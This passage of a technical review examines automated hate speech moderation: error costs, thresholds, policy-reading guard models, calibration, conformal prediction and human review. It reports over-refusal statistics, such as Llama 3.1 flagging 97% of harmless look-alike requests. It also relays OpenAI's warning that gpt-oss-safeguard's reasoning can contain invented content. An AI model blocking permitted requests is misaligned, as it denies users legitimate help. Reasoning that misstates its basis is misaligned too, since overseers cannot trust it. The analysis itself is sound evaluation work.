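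Hateful posts can be rarer still. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, trained native speakers labelled random samples of tweets from one day in September 2022. An average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages. At that rate, about 4% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

### What each error costs

Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* combines the two errors into one cost:

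$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of harmful content, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Without a filter, FA is 0 and Miss is 1, so the cost is $\pi\lambda$. The filter in the example raises 49,500 false alarms and catches 8,000 hateful messages, so it has a lower cost than no filter only if $\lambda$ is above 6.2.

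The paper does not compare its models with using no filter. When 1% of content is harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the model with the lowest weighted error is OLMo-2-7B, a small general-purpose model that flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones. Its weighted error is 0.151, but using no filter would give only 0.100.

In a chatbot, a false alarm blocks a harmless question or withholds a harmless answer, which is annoying, but the user notices at once. If the guard model misses a hateful request, the chatbot may still decline it, and a second check can look at the reply. In a comment section, every reader sees a missed comment until somebody removes it, so the harm grows with the audience. False alarms do the most harm on a site that deletes flagged comments automatically. At the error rates above, such a site would remove six acceptable comments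 for every hateful one.

Filtering training data doesn't directly silence anyone, and losing a random 5% of a huge collection would hardly matter. But the losses wouldn't be random if the filter worked like GGuard, which raised far more false alarms on texts about Black people and Muslims than on texts about nonbinary people. If 2% of the texts mention a certain group, and the filter wrongly removes 45% of those but only 5% of the rest, texts mentioning the group would fall from 2% to 1.2% of the collection.

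### Setting a threshold for each use

A deployer can adjust the threshold to account for these drawbacks. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard designed to let users choose which categories count as unsafe and how sensitive the guard should be.

Moving the threshold can fix a badly placed cut-off but not poor ranking. Perspective's cut-off was badly placed for ToxiGen, where it missed three quarters of the hateful texts despite ranking them fairly well. Ranking was poor on the Twitter samples, where no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. Perspective was the best available classifier for all eight, but its average precision (in effect, the area under the precision-recall curve) was only 0.11 for English and ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French. GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer under a written definition, achieved high recall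 only with very low precision.

The same scores are more useful for deciding what a person should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, the top 32,000 would contain about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. A reviewer reading those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if the tweets came in random order. Automatically deleting all 32,000 would be a mistake for 95% of them.

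Choosing a threshold also takes a lot of labelled data. The random English sample contained 30,000 tweets, but only 58 were hateful. With so few, an estimated miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Labelling only high-scoring posts would find hateful ones faster, but it would leave out the hateful posts the model misses, which have low scores.

A prompted model may also need a new threshold when its prompt changes. *Safety-Flag* includes a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Llama 3.1 flagged 97% of them. Rewording the instructions cut this to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for the two answers cut it to 33%.

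### Guards that read the deployer's policy

Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much if the guard enforces a different rule from the one the deployer wants. A deployer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard can change the rule by editing the policy in the prompt. If the policy is long, the prompt can include only the relevant passages. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) retrieves them from a hate speech policy with explanations and edge cases.

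OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models apply several policies at once. The larger model matched every reference label for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would match all ten labels only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used. On the company's 2022 moderation set, F1 was 82.9% for the specialised model and 80.4% for the general one, so the extra training seems to help most when a model applies several policies at once.

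None of these tests changes the policy on hate speech to see whether the verdicts change accordingly. The closest evidence is from *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), which tested two small prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 500 tweets. The models first selected tweets to remove without being given any criteria, then did so again under a loose policy that prohibited only the explicit dehumanisation of protected groups. The table shows how many of its initial removals each model reversed under the loose policy.

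| Original label | Correct verdict under the loose policy | Llama: switched to allow | Mistral: switched to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Allow | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Neither | Allow | 74.5% | 88.5% |
| Hateful | Remove | 23.3% | 55.0% |

Both models followed the new policy on most offensive tweets, but the paper's overall success rates, 50.9% for Llama and 73.4% for Mistral, are misleading. They count every switch to "allow" as a success, even for hateful tweets that should stay removed according to the paper's own answer key. Mistral's rate is higher partly because it allowed more than half of the hateful tweets it had first removed. Some of those switches may be right, since a tweet can be hateful without explicitly dehumanising anyone.

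The same problem affects the results for a strict policy against anything offensive. Llama switched to removing 37.4% of the harmless tweets it had allowed, and Barreto and colleagues count these new false alarms as successes. The figure fell to 5.1% after fine-tuning on 1,500 examples labelled under the strict policy, in which such tweets were marked as allowed. Llama still switched to removing 79.2% of the offensive tweets it had allowed, so fine-tuning seems to have taught it to apply the policy with far fewer false alarms. Barreto and colleagues instead interpret the drop to 5.1% as greater resistance to the policy.

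The first step of the experiment is a little uncertain because the published prompt is for reviewing a "health claim". If the study did use that wording for tweets, it could have affected which ones the models removed at first.

Models trained as guards don't necessarily follow a policy more closely than general-purpose models do. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking unsafe texts and deleting from the policy only the rule that each text violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a guard model, switched in only 36%. The test wasn't specific to hate speech, but a deployer could easily repeat it with a hate policy.

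Reading gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning is a weaker check. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

### A third label for disputed content

A written policy will still leave some cases unclear. A deployer can have a person review the cases that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", instead of counting them all as safe or all as unsafe.

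The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages scores from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each test set. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. On OpenAI's moderation set and Aegis, the largest model's best scores average 86.4, but one comes from loose mode and the other from strict mode. The average would be 80.1 with strict mode on both sets and 78.7 with loose mode on both.

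*OpenGuardrails* argues that a "controversial" label increases the cost of human review, and offers adjustable thresholds instead. Two thresholds can create the same middle category, for example if a deployer blocks texts that score above 0.8, passes those below 0.3 and reviews the rest. But with thresholds, the deployer controls how many texts fall in the middle.

The extra review would be easier to justify if the texts labeled "controversial" were the ones people disagree about, but there seems to be no published test of this. A simple test would use a dataset with many annotators per text and compare how often the label appears on texts that divide annotators and on texts they agree about. The label may not match human disagreement, because it comes from conflicts between two models, and one of them may have misclassified a text that people find clear.

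### Training on local data

Some errors come from words that a general moderator doesn't recognize. In Singapore, for example, the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India has become a slur for Indian nationals. Retraining can teach a model such words, although SafePhi shows that higher scores on one benchmark may not carry over to others.

Foo and Khoo, of the government agency GovTech Singapore, built LionGuard from 8.9 million comments on local forums. Few comments were unsafe, so they drew half of their 138,000 texts from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. They had three language models label the texts, using a prompt with explanations of Singlish slang, examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They had also tried Llama 2, but it labelled nearly every text unsafe.

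The overall safe-or-unsafe classifier was trained only on the 72% of texts on which all three models agreed. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a ridge classifier combines them into a weighted sum. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| System | Unsafe overall | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.819 | 0.480 |
| OpenAI | 0.675 | 0.228 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.212 |
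| Llama Guard | 0.459 | 0.190 |

Differences in policy may explain part of LionGuard's overall lead. About 87% of the unsafe texts had the label "toxic", which covers rude and profane language, and OpenAI's endpoint has no such category. The result for hate is more convincing because LionGuard and OpenAI define hate in almost the same way, but the test set probably contains only about 80 hateful texts.

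At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of unsafe texts and OpenAI's moderator caught 56%, but only 63% of LionGuard's flags were correct, compared with 74% of OpenAI's. Using an embedding model trained on local language did not help, as the same design with SingBERT, which was trained on Singaporean and Malaysian English, scored only 0.194 overall. The gain seems to have come from combining local labels with a strong general embedding model.

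A more serious problem is that the same three models produced both the training labels and the test labels. If LionGuard learned those models' mistakes, repeating them would raise its test score. Foo and Khoo's check against crowd workers suggests that the models missed most of the comments that the workers unanimously called hateful. LionGuard may therefore be better than its competitors at reproducing these labels without catching much of what Singaporeans consider hateful. A fairer test would use new comments labelled by local people under the same policy.

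### Sending uncertain cases to people

A deployer can also let the model decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to a person. This helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which is a different property from calibration. *Safety-Flag* tests both properties on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the gap $z$ between the model's raw values for "flag" and "do not flag" by a number $T$, which the deployer fits on labelled examples:

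$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

If $z$ is 4, the probability of a flag is 0.98 without the correction and 0.69 with a $T$ of 5. Fitting $T$ for each model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But dividing $z$ by a positive number doesn't change its sign or the order of the items by confidence, so the model's verdicts stay the same, and so do the items with the lowest confidence.

To test whether low confidence identified errors, the study set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if for human review. Removing these items lowered the error rate from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo's error rate fell the least, from 32.2% to 24.7%, although OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors.

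The study also ran four guard models on the same items, except those from one dataset about everyday morality. The table's last column, AURC, is the error rate on the automated items, averaged over different shares of items sent to people. Lower is better in every column.

| System | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
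| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models on average, but the general models' average includes Llama 3.1, which flagged most harmless items. Without it, their average false alarm rate would be 23%. The strongest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a false alarm rate of about 20% and a miss rate of about 9% on these datasets. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the test data. ShieldGemma missed many items partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Only one of the datasets, ToxiGen, is mainly about hostility to groups, so the table is only a rough guide to how the guards handle hate speech.

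#### How much people can review

Reviewing half of all messages is unrealistic on a large platform. At 100 messages an hour, half a million would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 57,500 flagged messages in the opening example would take 575 hours. That could keep the 49,500 acceptable messages from being removed, but the 2,000 hateful ones that the filter missed would stay up.

The Twitter study simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by engagement as well as hate score. It multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its engagement, and three reviewers judged each of the highest-ranked tweets. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all such engagement. With Twitter's reported staffing, the queue would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across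 six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that reviewers reach the tweets in time and always recognise hate. The simulation also counts the first ten minutes of engagement as prevented, even though it can't rank the tweets without that engagement. The estimates are therefore only a proxy for the later engagement that a real queue could prevent. However, assigning three reviewers to every tweet probably overstates the cost.

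#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide which posts are uncertain enough for review. It can output more than one label for a post when the model's probabilities don't justify choosing between them.

The deployer starts with a calibration set of human-labelled posts that the model did not train on. Each post gets a non-conformity score, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the human label. With 99 posts and a target of 90%, the deployer sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new post, the output includes every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

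Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so a label is included if its probability is at least 0.3. A post with probabilities of 0.95 for normal, 0.04 for offensive and 0.01 for hateful gets only the label "normal". A post with 0.12, 0.48 and 0.40 gets both "offensive" and "hateful", and goes to a reviewer. If new posts come from the same mix as the calibration posts, the labels a post gets will include the human label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

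This guarantee is an average over all posts, so it can hold even when the method fails on hateful ones. If 1% of posts are hateful, the output could omit "hateful" for all of them and still include the right label 99% of the time. Setting a separate cut-off for each class solves this but requires enough labelled examples of hate. The method also assumes that the calibration labels are correct. If they are majority labels, the guarantee doesn't cover the views of annotators who were outvoted.

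*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used non-conformity scores to compare four small language models with individual annotators on four datasets covering hate speech, violence, offensiveness and acceptability. The models were generally less certain about texts on which the annotators disagreed more, which would help a review queue based on uncertainty pick out those texts. But when models chose a rating that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones, so such a queue would tend to miss these errors.

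Some of these errors may be minor. The annotators used four- or five-point scales, and three of the datasets had only about six ratings per text, so a model could easily choose a reasonable rating that no annotator picked. The study did not test a review queue, but Lai and colleagues cite Villate-Castillo and colleagues (2025), who used conformal prediction to trigger review by moderators.

### When the reviewers disagree

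When human reviewers decide the cases a model is uncertain about, they disagree with each other. Annotators in the Twitter study followed a detailed guide based on Twitter's policy, but their agreement on which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 overall and 0.42 for the English sample. Full guidelines produced much higher agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

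Imperfect reviewers can still make a filter much more accurate. If one reviewer judges each of the 57,500 flagged messages and is wrong 10% of the time, the platform will remove 7,200 hateful messages and 4,950 acceptable ones. This raises the share of correct removals from 14% to 59%. A majority vote of three such reviewers would raise it to 85% if their errors were independent. Extra votes help much less on messages that divide people evenly.

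Reviewers can also use information that the filter lacks, such as the thread, an attached image or what a slogan means during a particular protest. If they still disagree, a platform can reduce the post's visibility, which *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* suggests as a milder step than deletion.

A company that wants fewer reviewers, as Meta does, might try to predict each reviewer's decisions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets, some of them about hate speech. The algorithms did worse at predicting people who tended to disagree with others, and there was no clear evidence that they did better for people who had supplied more ratings. Predicted decisions would therefore be least reliable for dissenting reviewers, whose views a majority label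 already leaves out.
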